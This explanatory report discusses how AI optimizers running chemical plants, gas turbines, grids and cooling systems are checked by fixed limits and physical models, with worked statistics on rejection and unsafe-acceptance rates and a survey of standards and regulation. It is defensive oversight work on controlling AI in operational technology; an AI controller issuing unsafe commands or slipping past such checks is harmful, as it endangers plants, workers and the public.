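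Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR, which owned the plant at the time, trained the AI on a simulator (Yokogawa, 2022) and reviewed its behaviour against past and live data. For the next six months, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the AI only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted. The AI then ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or substandard product. Yokogawa (2023) announced the AI's formal adoption after almost a year of further testing.

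Rule-based limits constrain the AI, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stay active. Operators can switch back to ordinary control. The simulator was used in training and review, but the published accounts do not describe any prediction of each command's physical effects during operation.

ENEOS reports that the AI uses about 40% less steam than manual control and has run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. These results come from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. Even if they are accurate, the 35-day test is limited evidence. If the AI acted every 15 minutes, as the operators had, it made 3,360 decisions. With no failures among them, an engineer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,100 decisions would fail.

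The official results also leave out some doubts among the staff. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. A log of these calls, with the valve positions and the column level at the time, would have shown whether the operators were surprised or had noticed a real risk.

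### Turbines and boilers

Dubai's utility, DEWA, uses an AI controller from Siemens Energy to tune gas turbines. A turbine loses power as it ages, and the operator can recover some of that power by adjusting how the turbine burns fuel. The temperature of the gas entering the turbine is the important quantity, but the gas is too hot for any sensor to measure it directly. Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner* describes estimating this temperature from an energy balance.

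In simplified form, the heat from the fuel equals the mass flow of air times its specific heat times the rise in temperature. Suppose the fuel supplies 800 MW, the compressor delivers 700 kg of air a second at 420°C, and the specific heat is 1.2 kJ per kilogram per degree. The temperature then rises by about 950 degrees, so the gas reaches about 1,370°C. If the fuel meter reads 1% high, the estimate is about 10 degrees too high.

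In Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*, a Siemens Energy executive describes a system in which a physical model estimates the turbine's state and a separate module uses reinforcement learning to adjust the combustion. The executive writes that the AI and the physical model also monitor the turbine together, so that the adjustments never endanger stable combustion. The article doesn't explain whether this monitoring can block a command before the turbine carries it out.

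The same article reports gains of up to 3.5 MW per turbine. DEWA's *Gas Turbine Intelligent Controller boosts power generation by 29 MW* (2026) reports a total gain of 28.9 MW for 14 turbines, or about 2.1 MW each. Both figures come from the companies involved, and neither account covers rejected commands or interventions. GE Digital (2022) reports fuel savings of 0.5% to 1% from its own turbine-tuning software.

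Su and colleagues also describe DeepThermal, which adjusts combustion at four coal-fired power stations in China. It raised combustion efficiency by up to 0.52% in experiments of 60 to 90 minutes. Its training method discourages violations of limits but can't rule them out, and such short experiments reveal little about rare failures.

### Contingency analysis on power grids

Grid operators already use a physics-based check called contingency analysis. They normally run it before changing generator outputs or opening a line for maintenance, to test the planned state against the N-1 rule. For each line, transformer or generator on its list, the software removes that component from the grid model, solves the power flow and compares the result with the limits.

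With the DC equations, the test for lines is

*f*ᵢ + *d*ᵢₖ *f*ₖ ≤ *E*ᵢ

for every line *i* and every line *k* that might fail. Here *f* is the flow on each line before the failure, and *d*ᵢₖ is the share of line *k*'s flow that would move to line *i*. *E*ᵢ is line *i*'s emergency rating, which is higher than its normal rating because it applies only for a short time.

Suppose the town with two lines draws 90 MW, with line 1 carrying 60 MW and line 2 carrying 30 MW. If line 1 fails, line 2 has to carry all 90 MW. This is above its normal rating of 80 MW, but is acceptable if the line can carry 95 MW for 15 minutes and the operator can bring the flow back to 80 MW within that time, such as by starting a local generator. If the operator has no way to do that, the town's draw has to come down to 80 MW before anything fails.

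Contingency analysis can test a proposal from an AI as easily as one from an engineer, since it needs only the planned state of the grid. It is unclear whether AI proposals went through it in 2025 and 2026. Grid-operating agents have mostly worked in simulators. Su and colleagues list no deployment that dispatches generators or switches lines on a transmission grid, and they consider reinforcement learning unsuitable for core dispatch because it may occasionally break limits.

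In the arrangement described for future use, the AI sends its actions through the energy management system, the control-centre software that usually includes contingency analysis. This makes it possible to test the actions, but the utility still has to program the system to withhold each one until it passes the analysis.

AI can also affect the analysis through its inputs. Utilities already use AI to forecast demand. If a forecast puts the town's demand at 90 MW, the schedule passes. But if the actual demand is 100 MW, losing line 1 would load line 2 beyond its emergency rating, even though the calculation was correct for 90 MW.

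AI that controls demand usually bypasses the grid operator's check. When a cooling system changes a chiller's setpoint, the grid operator sees only the resulting change in load. This hardly matters for one building, but it could matter if thousands of buildings used the same software and responded to the same price at the same moment.

### Fixed limits and physical predictions

The industrial installations above rely mainly on fixed limits, learned predictions or both.

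| Installation | What checked the AI's output | Published record of violations or interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Neural networks that predicted temperature and pressure, then operators | None |
| Google, 2018 | Operators' limits and a confidence test, then the local system's own limits | None |
| Google and Trane, 2022 | 59 action limits, 24 limits on predicted readings, then the building's control system | Violations about as frequent as under the old controller; no count of handbacks |
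| Yokogawa and ENEOS | Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks | No manual takeover in 35 days |
| Siemens Energy and DEWA | Monitoring with a physical model, in the vendor's account | None |
| Nanyang and Alibaba, 2026 | Digital twin, part physics and part learned, then experts | No service limits broken |

Fixed limits don't require a plant model, engineers can read them, and errors in the AI's predictions don't affect them. But they test each setting separately, so they can allow an unsafe combination of settings.

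Suppose a cooling loop is allowed to supply water at 6 to 11°C and 15 to 60 kg a second, and the water must return at no more than 20°C. An optimizer proposes 11°C and 15 kg a second. If the building produces 1 MW of heat, the water warms by about 16 degrees and returns at 27°C. The command passes a check of the supply temperature and flow limits, but a heat-balance calculation would show that the return water will be too hot.

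The engineer could prevent this by raising the minimum flow to 26.5 kg a second, which is enough for 1 MW even with water at 11°C. But at night, when the building may produce only 0.4 MW, 15 kg a second would be plenty. Pumping power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so the stricter limit would make the pump use more than five times as much power as necessary. A physical prediction lets the minimum flow follow the heat load, and the energy this saves can sometimes justify the prediction's cost to the utility.

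### What operators rarely publish

A plant may have no violations on record because its check blocked dangerous commands or because its optimizer never issued any. Suppose two plants each receive 100,000 commands in a year and neither breaks a limit. The check at the first plant rejected nothing, while the check at the second rejected 2,000 commands, 50 of which would have caused damage. Only the second plant has evidence that its check works, but its optimizer is also much more dangerous.

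To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs the rejection rate, the share of rejections that were mistaken and the number of near misses, such as unsafe commands that only the last layer of protection stopped. The accounts above don't give these figures. The indicators that Su and colleagues recommend for real deployments measure how often and how badly a system breaks its limits, but not how often a check intervenes.

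Many operators probably have the data. In each Trane trial, the AI made about 13,000 decisions, one every five minutes on alternate days for three months. During the six-month review at the Japanese plant, operators would have judged about 17,500 recommendations if one arrived every 15 minutes. The number they rejected would be a useful measure of how often people who knew the column disagreed with the AI. Companies may keep such figures private because they look bad to customers or could help an attacker find the limits, but totals published without the limits would give one little help.

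Publishing them might also help the vendors. Zhang and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of data-centre operators who trusted AI to make decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024, partly because operators could not see how the AI made its decisions.

False rejections are the hardest to count, because nobody sees what a blocked command would have done. Rerunning the command in the check's own simulator would only produce the same result. The Trane trials suggest a better method. On days when the old controller ran the plant, it sometimes took actions that the AI's limits would have blocked, and the readings from those days show whether those actions were safe.

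## Testing and certifying the check

Operators publish almost no error rates for the checks they use, so a utility has to test its own check to find out whether it works. The test requires commands with known effects, and many more of them than most studies have used.

### Two error rates

The unsafe acceptance rate is the share of unsafe commands that the check releases. The false rejection rate is the share of safe commands that it blocks.

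unsafe acceptance rate = unsafe commands released / all unsafe commands

false rejection rate = safe commands blocked / all safe commands

A stricter margin lowers the rate at which the check passes unsafe commands and raises the rate at which it blocks safe ones. Suppose the check predicts the load on line 2, which is rated at 80 MW, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2 MW. A tester sends many commands that would actually load the line to 82 MW, which is unsafe, and many that would load it to 76 MW, which is safe.

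| Highest predicted flow the check accepts | Unsafe acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 78 MW | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 76 MW | 0.13% | 50% |
| 74 MW | 0.003% | 84% |

Better predictions can lower both rates at once. If the standard deviation fell to 1 MW, a threshold of 78 MW would give rates of 0.003% and 2.3%.

The rates also depend on which commands the tester chooses. If every unsafe command would load the line to 100 MW and every safe one to 50 MW, a check with a threshold of 80 MW would make almost no errors. Published rates therefore mean little unless the developer also reports how close the test commands were to the limit.

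CISA and its partners advise operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. The same comparison is useful for a check. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 1% of safe commands and wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe ones. If it receives 100,000 commands, of which 1% are unsafe, it correctly rejects 990 unsafe commands and wrongly rejects 990 safe ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. If only 0.1% of the commands are unsafe, about nine in ten rejections are mistakes, even though the check's error rates are the same.

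### How many trials are enough

If the true unsafe acceptance rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a true rate of 0.6%, 500 trials would all be clean only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees no errors in 500 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.6%, but can't claim a much lower rate with the same confidence. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for *n* gives

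*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no errors, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one error occurs, showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials.

Only unsafe commands count as trials when estimating how often the check misses one. TwinGridShield's 1,000 trials included 461 unsafe commands, so even with an independent reference model, zero misses would have supported only a miss rate below about 0.65%. If an optimizer in service sends a command every five minutes and 1% of them are unsafe, collecting 3,000 unsafe ones takes almost three years. Testers therefore have to create them, for example by scaling up a safe command until it breaks a limit.

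The trials also have to be independent, which is harder to arrange than a large number of them. Suppose a tester takes 30 recorded states of a grid and tries 100 unsafe commands in each. If a breaker position is wrong in one of those states, the check may misjudge many of its 100 commands for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same state, a standard formula from survey statistics puts the value of the 3,000 trials at

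3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

independent ones. A clean result then supports a rate below about 1.1%, instead of 0.1%.

Finally, the trials have to come from conditions like those in service. If heatwaves with two power lines out account for 1% of operating time, 3,000 randomly chosen trials will include about 30 from such conditions. Thirty trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below about 10% in those conditions, where an error might do the most harm. It is better to test rare conditions separately and report an error rate for each.

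When a check fails a trial and its developers fix the fault, the earlier trials are no longer good evidence. The developers have now fitted the check to those cases, and the fix may have introduced another fault. They can keep the old cases to make sure old errors don't return, but they need new cases to measure the error rate.

### A reference model that can disagree

A tester needs a trusted source of correct answers, which software engineers call a test oracle. For a physical check, this is usually a second model that is more accurate than the check's own or that other engineers built independently. If both models are the same, any mistake in the physics or data appears in both, and the wrong decisions it causes pass the test.

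A check that uses the DC power flow needs at least an AC reference. In the earlier example of the restrung line 2, a DC reference would match the check's decision to send 300 MW to the town, while an AC reference would find no solution. A steady-state AC check needs a reference that simulates the seconds after a switch opens. The reference should also have its own equipment data, for example from nameplates and recent surveys. The tester should give the check the imperfect measurements it would receive in service, including old readings and readings from stuck sensors.

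Testers can find out whether the test works by planting faults in the check. For example, they can raise one line rating in the check's data by 20% and run the test again. If the unsafe acceptance rate doesn't rise, either the test has no commands near that line's limit or the reference uses the same altered rating.

The reference model makes errors too. If it mislabels one command in 200, testing against it can't show that a check errs less than once in 1,000. An engineer should examine each disagreement between the two models, and commands too close to the limit for the reference model to classify should count as unresolved instead of as passes.

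Xie concludes that AI in power systems needs stress tests and closed-loop validation before deployment. In closed-loop validation, the AI's actions change the simulated grid, and the AI must respond to the result. A check also needs closed-loop testing, because a series of individually correct rejections can still leave the plant stuck or make a pump switch on and off too often.

### Real controllers and a trial without control

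Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real controller, and often the real server that runs the check, to a real-time simulator of the plant. The simulator sends the controller the signals that sensors would send, and the controller's commands change the simulated plant.

Testing the check while it is connected to a real PLC exposes faults that a software test can miss. Suppose the check releases a command for 100 m³/h, but the PLC stores flows in tenths of a cubic metre. Unless the sending software multiplies the number by ten, the pump runs at 10 m³/h. A test of the check alone would miss this fault because the check's decision was correct. Engineers can also unplug the check's network cable during the test to see whether the fallback controller takes over in time.

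Real-time testing is slow. Running 3,000 one-hour pump commands on a single test rig takes 125 days, so engineers usually need to run large sets of tests in fast simulation and a smaller selection on hardware. Hardware-in-the-loop testing still uses a simulated plant, so it won't reveal errors in the plant model, such as a tank that is bigger than the real one.

CISA and its partners recommend a similar order for testing AI systems in OT. Operators start with simple tests on separate infrastructure, then move to realistic equipment, including hardware in the loop. They should continue in production only after enough of this testing. Virtual controllers can speed up testing where the physical effects don't matter.

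The check next goes through a trial period in which its output doesn't reach the equipment. It receives live measurements and the AI's proposals and records its decisions, while operators or the existing control system keep running the plant. The AI's proposals shouldn't take effect automatically during the trial, since nothing would stop a bad one.

Such a trial can use the operators' own commands to measure false rejections in the way the Trane trials suggested. It provides much less evidence about unsafe acceptance, because competent operators rarely carry out unsafe commands.

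A trial also shows how accurate the predictions are. At one command every five minutes, a month gives about 8,600 prediction errors. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 2 MW and the check keeps a margin of 10 MW. If they follow a normal distribution around zero, the true flow will exceed the prediction by more than the margin in about 1 in 3.5 million cases. But 8,600 readings without such an error are only enough to show that the rate is below about 1 in 2,900, even if the readings are independent. The 1 in 3.5 million figure depends on the assumed normal distribution, and a wrong breaker position can cause an error far outside it.

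A month in spring also contains no heatwave or winter peak. A year would be better, though an operator could give the system control earlier in a narrow range where a mistake would do little harm.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, the level sets the chance that the function fails when needed. For one that has to act more often or continuously, the level sets the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

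| Level | Chance of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean trials to show the highest permitted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | About 30,000 |

The last column applies the sample-size formula and is not part of the standard. Passing 30 tests isn't enough for a developer to obtain a level. IEC 61508 also prescribes how to specify, design and verify the system, with stricter methods at higher levels, because software faults come from design mistakes and, unlike hardware failures, don't occur at a steady rate.

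A physical check would often fall under the hourly figures, which are much harder to meet. If the proposer sends a command every five minutes and 1% of commands are unsafe, the check has to stop an average of 0.12 unsafe commands an hour. To keep dangerous failures below 10⁻⁵ an hour, the limit for SIL 1, it can release at most one in 12,000 of those unsafe commands. Showing this by testing alone would take about 36,000 trials with unsafe commands and no failures. The target is easier to reach if the proposer rarely sends unsafe commands, but the utility then has to show that the rate will stay that low.

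The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and a third has been in preparation. The 2010 edition mentions AI only briefly. Its table of software techniques advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

IEC 61511 (second edition, 2016) applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. The safety instrumented system has to be separate and independent enough that a fault in the ordinary control system can't compromise it, unless the control system itself meets the standard.

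The standard also lets a designer claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary control system, including a check on a supervisory server. Suppose an optimizer would overflow a tank of dangerous liquid once a year, and the company's target is once in 1,000 years. Even if tests suggest that the check misses only one unsafe command in 1,000, the designer can claim only that it reduces overflows to one in ten years. A separate safety function at SIL 2, with a failure chance of at most 0.01, must provide the remaining hundredfold reduction. That function could be a level switch that closes a valve, which requires no prediction.

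### Standards for AI in safety systems

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a non-AI safety function protects, and in the design of safety functions. A physical check on an AI proposer falls under the second use. But TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail.

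Its successor is a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope is unchanged and includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. On 11 April 2026, ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples of application. Technical specifications can contain requirements, so the series could eventually give assessors firmer criteria, but the draft can still change.

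In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners note that existing international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of operational technology (OT). The three standards they recommend, from the European body ETSI, concern cybersecurity.

### The guidance from CISA and its partners

The December 2025 guidance, from nine agencies in seven countries, states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. Models have improved since then, but even an accurate one may make the same errors as the proposer or receive false measurements.

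This leaves room for a language model to propose commands if a separate component checks that they are safe. The agencies recommend setting thresholds for when the AI's output is unsafe or too inaccurate, and failsafe mechanisms that then return the process to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They don't require the safety check to calculate physics.

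A utility could follow all of this guidance with fixed limits, an alert operator and a reliable fallback. A physics-based check would help it set the thresholds, but the guidance doesn't require one. The guidance also isn't legally binding.

### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors in the United States. In October 2024, it published an assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found the framework "generally sufficient" for AI, though some areas might need clearer guidance.

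Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists 71 guides with potential gaps. One set of gaps concerns test programmes before a reactor starts up, which may leave out AI, and another concerns guides that assume a person will carry out an action. The assessment led to recommendations for guidance on testing rare events and on fail-safe design. A working group then ranked new rulemaking among its least preferred options. Dennis notes that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

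Testing and certification matter most for safety functions, and reactor operators have so far not used AI for these. The *Status report on regulatory criteria*, which reviews the rules for AI in nuclear plants, found AI in use only for work not related to safety.

The more recent rulemaking, NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), concerns small reactors that might run with few or no operators on site. NRC published this proposed rule, known as Part 57, on 1 May. NRC's summary, *Proposed Part 57*, lists remote and autonomous operation among the features applicants could include.

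To qualify, a reactor would have to limit the harm from an accident largely through its own design, such as by removing heat without pumps or operators. The applicant has to show that in a severe accident, the most exposed member of the public would receive less than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), roughly four years of average natural background radiation. One permitted method assumes a severe release of radioactive material, however unlikely it is. This kind of safety case does not depend on the error rate of an AI controller or its check, which is a great advantage because that rate is so hard to measure. It requires a physical analysis of the reactor but no prediction before each command.

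The proposed rule would also let applicants define some regulatory terms, including "safety-related", if they can justify their definitions. An applicant's own analysis could then partly determine whether a command check needs the strictest quality controls.

A presidential order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final Part 57 rule. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order was a different rule, on reusing test data from government reactor programmes. Part 57 was therefore still a proposal less than four weeks before its deadline.

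The abstract of *GURU* makes the stronger claim that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" its pattern, in which learned models generate proposals and validated physics determines the outcome. Its sources include the NRC's gap assessment, the proposed Part 57, a presidential memorandum and an unfinished aviation standard. The paper acknowledges that these do not form a single certification regime. It interprets the gap assessment as setting an expectation that physics-based models will be used in safety-significant roles. Of these official positions, this comes closest to requiring a physical check, but an expectation in a gap assessment doesn't bind an operator. *GURU*'s developer also has an interest in the stronger reading.

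### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which is binding law, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness but does not prescribe a physics-based check. Providers in this category normally assess their own compliance, with no outside certifier.

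The act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, and gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. A neural network that checks pump commands would probably qualify, but a check that consists of equations and fixed limits written by engineers may not count as an AI system. In that case, the act would place fewer duties on the provider of the more dependable design. An optimizer that only reduces pumping costs might not count as a safety component either. However, the act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and an optimizer that can overflow a tank arguably meets it.

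The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for this category until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Providers should check the act's current text before planning around either date.

### What remains unregulated

| Document | Status | Main demand | Physics-based check of each command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Standard, binding where a law or contract adopts it | Failure targets and development methods | No |
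| IEC 61511 | Same, for process plants | Protection independent of ordinary control | No |
| TR 5469 | Technical report | None, describes methods | No |
| Guidance from CISA and partners | Voluntary | Oversight, testing and failsafes | No |
| Proposed Part 57 | Still a proposal on 28 October 2026 | Small consequences even in a severe accident | No |
| EU AI Act | Law, with the start date for these duties under revision | Risk management, oversight and robustness | No |

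The closest existing requirement comes from NERC's reliability standards. Transmission operators in North America must assess the current state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen after likely failures. This normally involves the power flow calculations that a physical check would use, and the requirement applies whether a person or an AI is making the decisions. But an AI that sends a command every five minutes can send six between two assessments, and the standards don't require the operator to hold each command until the calculation has finished.

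These documents contain no equivalent for water utilities or data-centre cooling plants. None of them sets a maximum unsafe acceptance rate for a command check, specifies how independent the reference model must be, or requires operators to publish rejected commands. Until a regulator sets such terms, a utility can put them in its purchase contract. For example, it could require no more than one unsafe acceptance in 1,000 at 95% confidence, measured on unsafe commands close to the limits, and a reference model that the vendor did not supply.
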